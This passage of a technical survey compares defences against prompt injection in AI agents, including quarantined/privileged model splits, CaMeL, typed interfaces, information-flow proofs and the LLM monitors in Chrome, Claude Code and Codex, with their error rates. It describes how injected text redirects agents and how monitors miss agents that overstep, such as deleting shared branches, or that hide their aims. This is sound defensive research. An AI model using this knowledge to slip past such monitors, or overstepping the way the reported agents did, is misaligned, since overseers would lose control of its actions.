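A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of tokens, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which sentences are instructions and which are data. A string can therefore be valid in its field and still redirect the model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces prompt injection to this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Willison, the software developer who coined the term, modelled it on SQL injection, in which a program pastes a stranger's text into a database command. Databases have a remedy because SQL has a grammar, which Dejector relied on, but English has nothing equivalent.

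Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of injected instructions a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. People who hold this second view would rather keep untrusted text away from any model with power. They split the system into a *quarantined* model, which reads the untrusted content and has no tools, and a *privileged* model, which chooses the actions and never reads that content. Designs differ mainly in what they let the quarantined model send back. In the three designs below, the privileged model plans the agent's actions, but the same reasoning would apply to a monitor that is a language model.

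### Variables that the privileged model can't read

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the first of these designs. It adds a *controller*, an ordinary program that passes data between the two models and carries out actions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
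2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under the name `$VAR1`.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

The privileged model receives only the two names, which later writers call *opaque variables*. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has the tools. Willison allowed an exception for when the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

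Willison called the solution "pretty bad". Developers have to guard every path between the models, because a single leak of untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The user also reads the summary, which an attacker could use to trick them into giving data away. Willison still preferred the design to asking the user to approve each action, since people soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

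The pattern also limits what an agent can do. At the hotel, the privileged model could pass on a reservation number it can't see, but it couldn't read a guest's email to decide whether the guest wants a cancellation or a later arrival.

### CaMeL: a program that tracks where its data came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that passing on an unseen value has its own risk. In Willison's account, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. If someone has tampered with the notes, it may extract the wrong one, and the document goes to a stranger even though the privileged model's plan was correct.

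Their system, CaMeL, has the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Modelled on Willison's example, a program for the hotel might look like this:

```
mail = get_last_email()
number = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Which reservation does the guest want to cancel? [mail]",
    output_schema=int
)
cancel_reservation(number)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records which values each value came from. `number` comes from `mail`, which a stranger may have written, so `number` counts as untrusted too. Each value carries *capabilities*, tags that record its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The hotel's policy might allow a cancellation only if the reservation belongs to the address that sent the email, with any other request referred to staff.

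Setting `output_schema=int` keeps sentences out of the reservation field, but it accepts 4472 as well as 4471. The policy would stop a stranger from cancelling someone else's booking, but it wouldn't help a guest who holds both reservations and wants to keep one, because either number passes.

CaMeL's split also benefits privacy. Extracting a number from an email is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine. The company that hosts the privileged model then never receives the email.

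Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Somebody has to write and update the policies, and if the system refers too many cases to its user, careless approval becomes a problem again. The approach has nonetheless influenced products, including a model in Google's Chrome browser that vets an agent's actions.

### Numbers and fixed choices

In CaMeL and the dual-model pattern, the privileged model mostly works without knowing what the untrusted content says. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, turned Willison's exception for fixed categories into a general rule. Their quarantined agent may send the privileged agent four types of value:

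- *Integers* and *floating-point numbers* can state a quantity, but an instruction needs words.
- A *boolean* is either true or false.
- A *choice from a fixed list* may contain words, but the developer has written and vetted every option.

The quarantined agent can combine several values in a list or a record. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists because a long enough run of harmless values could spell out a message. Free text may pass only as an opaque variable. The structured-output feature that most model providers offer enforces the format. The privileged agent may send anything to the quarantined agent.

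Their shopping agent shows how this works. A user describes a product, and the agent searches a shop, opens product pages and buys the best match. Anyone can write a review, so a review may contain an injection. In the protected version, the quarantined agent reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant and coherent the review is. The privileged agent receives the median of each score and the number of reviews, so it can discount a small sample.

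Suppose five reviews earn support scores of 9, 8, 9, 7 and 8, for a median of 8. If text in the last review hijacks the quarantined agent and changes that review's score to 0, the median is still 8, whereas the average drops from 8.2 to 6.6. Types keep the reviewer's words from the privileged agent, and the median limits the effect of one manipulated score. A seller who posts dozens of fake reviews could still shift the median. The privileged agent also reads the rest of the product page in full, including the description, so this version protects against malicious reviewers but requires trusting sellers.

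The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined agent turns the other person's messages into a list of one-hour slots from a fixed timetable, while the meeting's topic and place travel in an opaque variable. The privileged agent compares the slots with the user's calendar and either adds the meeting or proposes other times. A separate model that never sees the incoming messages writes the reply.

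Bug fixing needed the most elaborate design. The quarantined agent reads the bug report, which may come from a stranger, and explores the code. It returns a bug type from a list of about fifty, one of three repair sizes, and a list of suspicious regions. Each region consists of a file's position in a sorted list, the first and last line numbers, and a role such as "region suspected to contain the bug". A planner, which sees the code but not the report, uses this output to write three repair plans in ordinary English. A quarantined judge that has read the report picks one and returns only its number. The privileged agent then attempts the repair using the chosen plan and the list of regions.

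| Agent | Model | Tasks completed: unprotected | Tasks completed: protected | Attacks that succeeded: unprotected | Attacks that succeeded: protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Jacob and colleagues used one fixed attack text for each agent, so the zeros confirm that the software works as intended. The security claim rests instead on the argument that values of these types can't contain an instruction.

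The figures for completed tasks are harder to interpret. The shopping test used WebShop, a simulated store that rewards the agent for matching the attributes and price in the user's request. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. Reducing those reviews to scores was very unlikely to hurt the agent, because the test doesn't reward it for using them. The calendar result is more convincing, because the agent has to learn when the other person is available to find a free slot. But time slots fit naturally into a fixed list. The protected agent completed about a third fewer tasks when it worked from bug reports, which don't fit such a list.

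Jacob and colleagues also concede that their method doesn't stop misinformation. An outsider who can't give the privileged agent orders can still make the quarantined agent report a bad score or the wrong file.

### Proofs about labels

Willison argued for the dual-model pattern informally, and CaMeL came without a proof that its tracking works. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) supply such a proof for their own system, LLMbda, a small programming language in which prompting a model is a basic operation. Every value carries a label, such as "untrusted" or "secret", and whatever the program computes from the value inherits the label. Conversations with the model also carry labels, so once an untrusted message enters a conversation, all later replies in it count as untrusted. A program can therefore read an email in a separate conversation and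 then discard that conversation, which gives it the dual-model split without a fixed architecture.

The main theorem establishes *noninterference*, which means that if a program runs twice and only the untrusted inputs change, any part of the result not labeled "untrusted" must stay the same. Because models answer partly at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of results. The one exception is that untrusted inputs may affect whether the program finishes.

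The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and they run agents on the same interpreter that the proof describes, except for the network call to the model. This avoids the gap CBCL has between its proofs and its Rust version. By contrast, they found that CaMeL's tracking missed some information that passed through a program's branches and retries.

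Strict labels would rule out much useful work. For example, the hotel could never act on a reservation number from an email. LLMbda therefore has a command, `endorse`, that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. In one example, the quarantined conversation picks a category for an email from a short list, and the agent uses the category as the subject of its reply. An outsider can influence the choice of category but can't write the subject line. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value never weakens the protection of secrets.

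Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. They ran each task three times. They also ran CaMeL with and without its policies.

| System | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 (of 48) | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without `endorse` | not tested | 26 |
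| CaMeL without policies | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 | 18 |

Across three models, Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Much of that resistance came from the split itself. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so the labels added little protection, and only the other 47 combinations really test them.

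The comparison with CaMeL probably makes Randori look better than it is. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its planning model decide which values to endorse. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops the planner from endorsing too much, although the planner makes these decisions before any untrusted text arrives. The comparison also covers only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are close to 20 percentage points either way.

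### Proofs by comparison

Noninterference for secrets is too strict for some agents. An assistant that answers meeting requests with its owner's free hours reveals private data, as its owner intends. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, therefore compares each agent with an imaginary *reference agent* that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. An agent is *relatively secure* if injected instructions don't let an outsider tell apart any private facts that they couldn't already tell apart by sending the reference agent some other input. The definition applies only to agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted.

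Dongol used Isabelle, another proof checker, to judge small model agents. In the dual-model cases, the quarantined model receives the owner's private notes and an outsider's email, then drafts a reply, which the plan sends.

- Without tags, the agent leaks, because a hijacked quarantined model can put the notes into its draft.
- With tags like CaMeL's, the agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does. But every draft comes partly from private notes, so the monitor refuses the honest reply as well.
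- If the plan instead uses the tagged answer to choose between two fixed, public messages, both messages pass the check and the choice between them leaks. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to prevent this, which Dongol leaves for future work.

The first verdict qualifies a claim by Jacob and colleagues, who argue that the quarantined agent can safely read anything because it can't choose actions. That is true only if the agent holds no secrets or its output stays inside the system. If the system later emails an opaque variable to a stranger, that variable can carry whatever the quarantined agent has read.

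Dongol also proved that an agent is relatively secure under any plan if the monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and never gives the tools back. The proof assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single call, at a moment that doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. The drawback is that the agent in the hotel example could no longer answer an email after reading it.

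Under the theorem relevant to typed values, if nothing in the privileged model's input can act as an instruction, the agent behaves exactly like the reference and is relatively secure under every plan and every monitor. Dongol names a typed interface as one way to meet that condition. The theorem doesn't show that types do meet it, because that also depends on how the model reacts to the values it receives. If a model treated the number 7 as an instruction, no format would meet the condition. That seems far-fetched for one small number, but ruling it out still requires an assumption about models.

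### A yes or no that a model shouldn't give

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison from what an agent reveals to what it does. An agent has *relative integrity* if everything it does under attack is something the reference might do, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted input. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. An injection that changes the payee passes this test, because an invoice naming that payee would have had the same effect. An injection that adds a second payment fails, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice. The definition separates injection from false information, and Jacob and colleagues limit their method at the same point.

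One of Dongol's cases shows that even a boolean from a quarantined model can be too much to accept. A support desk agent holds a customer's credential and order details. It asks the quarantined model whether an incoming email contains the credential, and sends the details if the answer is yes. A misleading email may get a "yes" without containing any credential. The agent still satisfies both relative security and relative integrity, because the reference already confirms or denies each guess at a credential and sends the same reply to an honest customer. Dongol therefore adds *relative robustness*, which requires the same runs of the reference to match both the leak and the actions. The support desk fails this test because one misleading email works for every customer, whereas an outsider facing the reference would need the right credential each time.

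The danger appears in recorded answers from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard an account. Dongol found 43 defences there that a single input had defeated. Dongol picked these cases because they failed, so they don't show how common the weakness is.

In the repaired version, the quarantined model only extracts whatever credential the email contains, and ordinary code compares it with the record. Dongol proved that this version is robust whatever the model does. At the hotel, a developer should likewise ask the quarantined model which booking code the email quotes, and have the booking system check whether the code is right.

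### Tasks that need the text

An obvious objection is that some tasks depend on the original wording of a text. A hotel guest may ask for the room with the view of the harbour, or explain that a cancellation depends on a sister's flight. A developer can give the privileged model only the fields that someone anticipated. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop in bug fixing to this limit, since real bug reports rely on explanations in ordinary language. They settled on their format only after considerable testing on a separate set of tasks, and they suggest automating that work.

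Defenders of typed designs can answer that the trusted model often doesn't need to understand the text. It may only have to deliver the text, which it can do using an opaque variable. In other cases a pointer is enough. For example, the bug-fixing agent never reads the report, but it can examine the code that the report is about.

Jacob and colleagues also expect stronger models to make up some of the loss. They note that their protected agent scored 45.0%, close to the 48.0% that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored without protection on the full benchmark from which they drew their tasks. But a stronger model would also improve the unprotected agent, so the gap between the two may well remain.

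Neither answer helps when the untrusted text is itself the instruction. Both of Randori's failures came from one such task, in which the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of any defence that tracks where data comes from, and CaMeL's developers had already excluded the same case from what their system defends against. Without `endorse`, Randori blocked the attack but also couldn't complete the task when the file hadn't been tampered with.

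Other systems also complete fewer tasks under such restrictions. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules in the programming language Haskell. It completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 tasks for the chat service Slack without its policies and 8 with them. Its developers concluded that many of those tasks require data flows that no secure policy would permit, and suggested asking the user to confirm such steps. But Willison warned in 2023 that users may click "OK" without reading.

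## The view that a model should judge meaning from a trimmed record

Figures from Anthropic now support Willison's warning about careless approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97% and reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. Most prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness by itself, but users seem to read plans more closely than commands.

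Users also write rules to stop the prompts, and these rules tend to be too broad. By June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written one, and many of the rules let through any Python script, which can do almost anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same habit in a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

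People who hold the third view would hand the user's decision to a second language model that works from a trimmed record.

### Requests that depend on what the user meant

Suppose the hotel's customer writes, "Please cancel the booking I made by mistake." A grammar can check that the agent's request names exactly one reservation, and a Cedar rule can check that the reservation belongs to this customer. Neither can determine which booking was the mistake, so a person or a model has to read the email.

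Coding agents often run into this. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete every one matching a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Every command is well formed, and nothing in the text of the delete command shows that it goes too far.

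The same command can also be right in one session and wrong in another. Anthropic says in its documentation that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history, but "force-push this branch" does. A policy language could allow a force-push when the user has asked for one, but, as with the hotel's Cedar rule, something would first have to turn the user's sentence into a value.

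A language-model monitor can also follow rules written in prose. Companies that use Anthropic's monitor describe their trusted servers, sensitive data and forbidden actions in ordinary sentences, and the model applies these descriptions to commands that nobody listed in advance. Fixed rules that match the opening words of a command miss the same command written another way.

Trębacz and colleagues write that, compared with traditional security systems, OpenAI's monitor "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". The monitor may give the same request different verdicts on different days. Analysis can show that an edit has made a Cedar policy more permissive, but nobody can run that kind of analysis on the monitor.

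### What three monitors receive

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all put such a monitor into a product, and they made different choices about what it may read.

Google announced the User Alignment Critic for its Chrome browser in December 2025. A planning model reads web pages and proposes actions, and the critic, a separate model, decides whether each action serves the user's stated goal. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, a design partly inspired by the dual-model pattern and CaMeL. Parker accepts that the critic therefore has less context but argues that its job is also simpler. Berschadski (2026) described the same arrangement in *Future Mode Part 2* in August 2026, and neither source gives an error rate.

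Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic "directly". The planner has read the page, so the page can still influence which action the planner proposes. Chrome therefore also restricts which websites the agent may use for a task, and the agent is supposed to ask the user's permission before making a purchase or sending a message.

Anthropic introduced *auto mode* for Claude Code in March 2026. Its monitor, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is a language model with a long prompt. Tools that only read or search files run without review, and so do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect and undo later. Shell commands, web fetches and most other requests go to the classifier, along with the user's messages and the agent's earlier requests. Anthropic leaves out the agent's prose, including its descriptions of its own commands, and all tool output.

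When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instructions appear in the second agent's transcript where the user's messages would be. A classifier given only that transcript would classify every task as authorised. Auto mode therefore checks a task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's own words are still in the record, and reviews the second agent's actions when it reports back.

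The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Anthropic prevents the classifier from reading its own settings from the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise include settings that grant it exceptions. But CLAUDE.md is often in that same folder, so the record can include text the user didn't type.

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access by default. It can run commands there without review. The monitor, itself a Codex agent, reviews only requests that would cross the sandbox's boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant requests and tool outputs, and the exact action awaiting approval. It can look up missing facts, though it rarely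 does. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning, the text a model generates before it answers.

| Monitor | Requests it reviews | What it receives | What the developers leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Every action the planner proposes | The user's goal and metadata about the action | Unfiltered web content |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Most requests other than reading files and editing the project | User messages, the agent's requests, CLAUDE.md | The agent's prose and all tool outputs |
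| Codex's Auto-review | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary | User messages, visible updates, relevant requests and tool outputs, the exact action | Hidden reasoning |

### Why auto mode leaves out explanations and results

Anthropic omits the agent's prose because the agent could use it to talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by asserting that the user had implicitly approved an action. It omits tool outputs because strangers' text enters the session through them, so leaving them out keeps most injected instructions away from the classifier. Anthropic also thinks the classifier seldom needs those outputs. If a file leads the agent to send passwords to an unknown website, the classifier can refuse without knowing about the file, because the user never asked for the transfer.

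Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results, but the classifier then did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With only the agent's requests, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions than in any other version, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose to give it the user's messages and the agent's requests.

This is the most direct evidence for trimming, but it is limited. The set contains only 52 cases, and Anthropic doesn't give figures for the versions it rejected or report the effects of prose and tool results separately. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its actions. If length was the problem, a stronger model might handle the full record, but a monitor that the agent can persuade would need trimming for longer.

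In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their own monitor on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. When the monitor received only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When it received the full dialogue, including tool outputs, 17.6% did, but it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, up from 52.0%. Nobody in these tasks was trying to persuade the monitor, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's reason for trimming. It does show that a fuller record can reduce harm, at least when the evidence of danger is in files the agent has already opened.

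Trimming also removes *provenance*, the record of where a value came from. Suppose the customer asks the hotel to cancel "my second booking", and the agent looks it up and asks to cancel booking 4472. A classifier like Anthropic's would receive the customer's sentence and the number but not the lookup result, so it couldn't tell whether the agent had found the number in the booking system or made it up. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback and accepts it in exchange for resistance to injection. Codex's reviewer could check the number against the lookup result, but that result might also contain a note from a stranger.

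Some of the agent's free text also remains in the trimmed record. Anthropic removes the prose around a request but keeps what the executor will carry out. In the hotel's format, the reason for a cancellation is an argument, so a false claim that the duty manager approved it would stay in the record.

### Error rates from Anthropic and OpenAI

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a single token, yes or no, and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, a second stage reasons at length about the same record before deciding. The second stage never reviews what the first allowed, so it can only lift blocks. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, on the 52 real cases of overstepping, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

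| | Harmless requests blocked (10,000 ordinary calls) | Dangerous requests allowed (52 real cases) | Dangerous requests allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product usable, since few people would tolerate a monitor that stops one harmless request in twelve. But it also lets through more than twice as many dangerous requests as the first stage alone. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it represents about nine actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no overstepping that went unnoticed.

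In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one case, it took "Clean up the PR", a request about a proposed code change, as permission for a force-push. In other sessions, it treated a user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is a problem for the third view, because its supporters want a language model precisely to judge consent.

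OpenAI's figures look better at first. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of boundary-crossing requests from OpenAI's internal use of Codex in March 2026. Including actions that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, and the reviewer refuses seven of the other 720. The agent finds a safer route in four of those seven cases and stops to ask the user in three.

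For safety they report *recall*, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer caught:

- On synthetic cases of overstepping, recall was 90.3%.
- On synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, it was 99.3%. Including deletions and tampering with data brought it down to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.
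- On the hard part of MonitoringBench, a set of recorded agent runs, the reviewer objected to at least one action in 96.1% of the runs.

OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate for overstepping can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI tested on synthetic cases and Anthropic on real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed only 5.7% of its synthetic cases, although those covered data theft rather than overstepping in general, so the choice of test set could account for the whole gap. The monitors also review different requests, since Codex's reviewer receives only those the sandbox has stopped. And OpenAI measured approval on requests that users had approved themselves, so its 99.1% is the rate at which the reviewer agreed with people who may have approved requests without checking them.

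Trębacz and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning time as the reviewer. They found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risks and working out what the user wanted. If this trend continues, these error rates will fall without any change to the channel.

### The tests behind the new default

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic justified the decision with four sets of results, which mostly compare auto mode with ordinary users rather than an ideal monitor.

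The first was an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

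The decline over a session fits the idea that people stop reading. The absolute level is less convincing, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and may have trusted the study's environment. A developer with access to a live customer database would probably be more careful, though care alone seems very unlikely to close a gap of 75 percentage points. Auto mode also allowed 116 commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

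Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, which are unlikely to resemble ordinary ones.

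For the third test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions over two weeks. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo withheld others for a second round. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7% across both sets. In the withheld set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

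The repair consisted mainly of giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work that a command would destroy. Claude Code can look up these facts without passing on the agent's account of them, and they fit into a few fixed values, much like the data that Jacob and colleagues let through to their privileged agent. Adding such facts to a trimmed record can restore some of the lost information without readmitting prose. But the classifier still lacks some context. According to Anthropic's documentation, it treats a repository as private unless the repository's address or something else in the record suggests otherwise. If the agent runs a command that reveals the repository to be public, the classifier receives the command but not its output.

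The fourth test concerned prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each against the current versions of Claude Code and Codex.

| System | Successful attacks with the monitor | Successful attacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence about the monitor because, as the last column shows, those models resisted nearly every attack on their own and left the classifier almost nothing to catch. The test is more informative about Codex, where Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, though the test can't separate their contributions. Trajectory Labs had developed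 the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved for Claude Code's users, but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Independent tests with ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, had already tested auto mode independently in April, on harder cases. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not always the exact target. For example, a user might ask the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where someone else also has a job for that ticket. A fixed policy determined which targets each request covered. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

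Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81.0%. Of these, 51 were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. The classifier reviewed the other 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 of them, or 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of 69 safe actions. The agent safely completed 29.7% of tasks without auto mode and only 32.8% with it.

Ji and colleagues say their 70.3% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic collected oversteps from real work, while their own tests deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their results fit Anthropic's account of where the classifier goes wrong. The classifier missed fewer unsafe actions when the request covered many targets than when it named one, which suggests that it responds more to the breadth of a command than to whether the user authorised that particular target. Part of this trend came from the mix of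 tasks. To check authorisation properly, the classifier would need information about who owns which job, which the agent got from tool outputs that auto mode removes. On these tasks, it is therefore hard to tell whether an error came from lost provenance or misread consent.

The most recent figures come from a comparison that Wu and colleagues published in October. They ran auto mode in the official Claude Code program, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and an open-weight model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so they measured the design and its rules rather than the product that Anthropic's customers use. The agent caused harm in 14.8% of the tasks in SABER, a benchmark of 682 coding tasks in which carelessness causes specific harm. Without a monitor, the same agent caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks, but that run used a different program, so the difference is only approximate.

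With auto mode, 62.7% of the 102 tasks with destructive tools ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no monitor. Auto mode blocked only 3.9% of the harmless twins, but it also blocked few of the dangerous commands. The user had asked for the exact command the agent ran, and the damage came from code that neither the user's message nor the command revealed, so a better understanding of what the user meant wouldn't help. Wu and colleagues left Codex out because its reviewer considers only requests to leave the sandbox, and most of the harms in their tests happen inside it.

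Ji and colleagues tested auto mode before Anthropic changed it over the summer, and Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier's model with a different one. Anthropic's current classifier may well handle ambiguous requests better than either result implies, but we can't tell from these experiments how much better.

### Fixed limits around the model

Neither company presents its monitor as a guarantee. Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the classifier has too little information about the environment. OpenAI's testers were able to mislead the reviewer in some cases, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such monitors ever to provide deterministic guarantees. They also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such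 a model could write an innocent-looking request or do harm inside the sandbox. Both companies suggest pairing these monitors with others that read the agent's reasoning, which can catch a harmful motive behind an innocent-looking action. A monitor that ignores the reasoning can still catch a harmful action when the agent has concealed its motive.

Both products also use rules that don't depend on the model's judgement. Codex has its sandbox, and Claude Code applies ordinary deny rules before the classifier receives a request. Anthropic tells administrators to write these rules for actions that must never happen. A clear instruction from the user can override most of the classifier's prohibitions. It can't override the one on sending private data outside the company, but a model still decides whether a given request falls under that prohibition. An individual developer can also add exceptions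 that outweigh some of the company's prose rules.

For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. This may still be good advice despite the experiment with paid testers, because someone who checks three important commands a day is in a different position from someone facing a fiftieth prompt. But the experiment suggests that the advice works only if the monitor keeps the number of prompts small.

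## The view that monitors should judge effects

People who hold the fourth view think the hidden-damage tasks of Wu and colleagues, on which auto mode did badly, show the normal situation for a coding agent. They want the monitor to judge a request by what it does when it runs, and care much less about how the agent writes it.

### A valid message with a program inside

A coding agent's most useful tool is the shell, which takes a line of text and runs it. If the hotel's agent had a shell, one of its requests might look like this:

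`{"action": "run_command", "command": "python3 cancel.py 4471"}`

This message has a narrow format, with two named fields that each hold a string, so a monitor can check all of it against a grammar. But the second string is a program in a Turing-complete language. It runs a Python program, `cancel.py`, and what happens to reservation 4472 depends on the contents of that file, which the message doesn't include.

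*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, explains why the effects of shell programs are hard to predict. The shell first *expands* a command, replacing wildcards and variables with what they stand for at that moment. It then leaves much of the work to other programs, whose behaviour depends on the state of the machine.

Both steps can surprise an honest user. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a script, written by a language model, that is supposed to clean up its own folder and works out the folder's name as it runs. If someone starts it from certain places, that step fails, the name comes out empty, and the script deletes everything the user has permission to delete. Wu and colleagues illustrate the second problem with the command `make clean && make`, which clears away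 old build files and compiles a project again, following instructions in the project's Makefile. Those instructions delete only the build folder in one project, but the source code and its history in another.

Developers can avoid the problem by giving agents typed tools such as `cancel_reservation` instead of a shell. That works for a hotel, where someone can list the actions in advance. It's much harder in software development, where every project has its own scripts, compilers and test programs.

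### Rules for the start of a command

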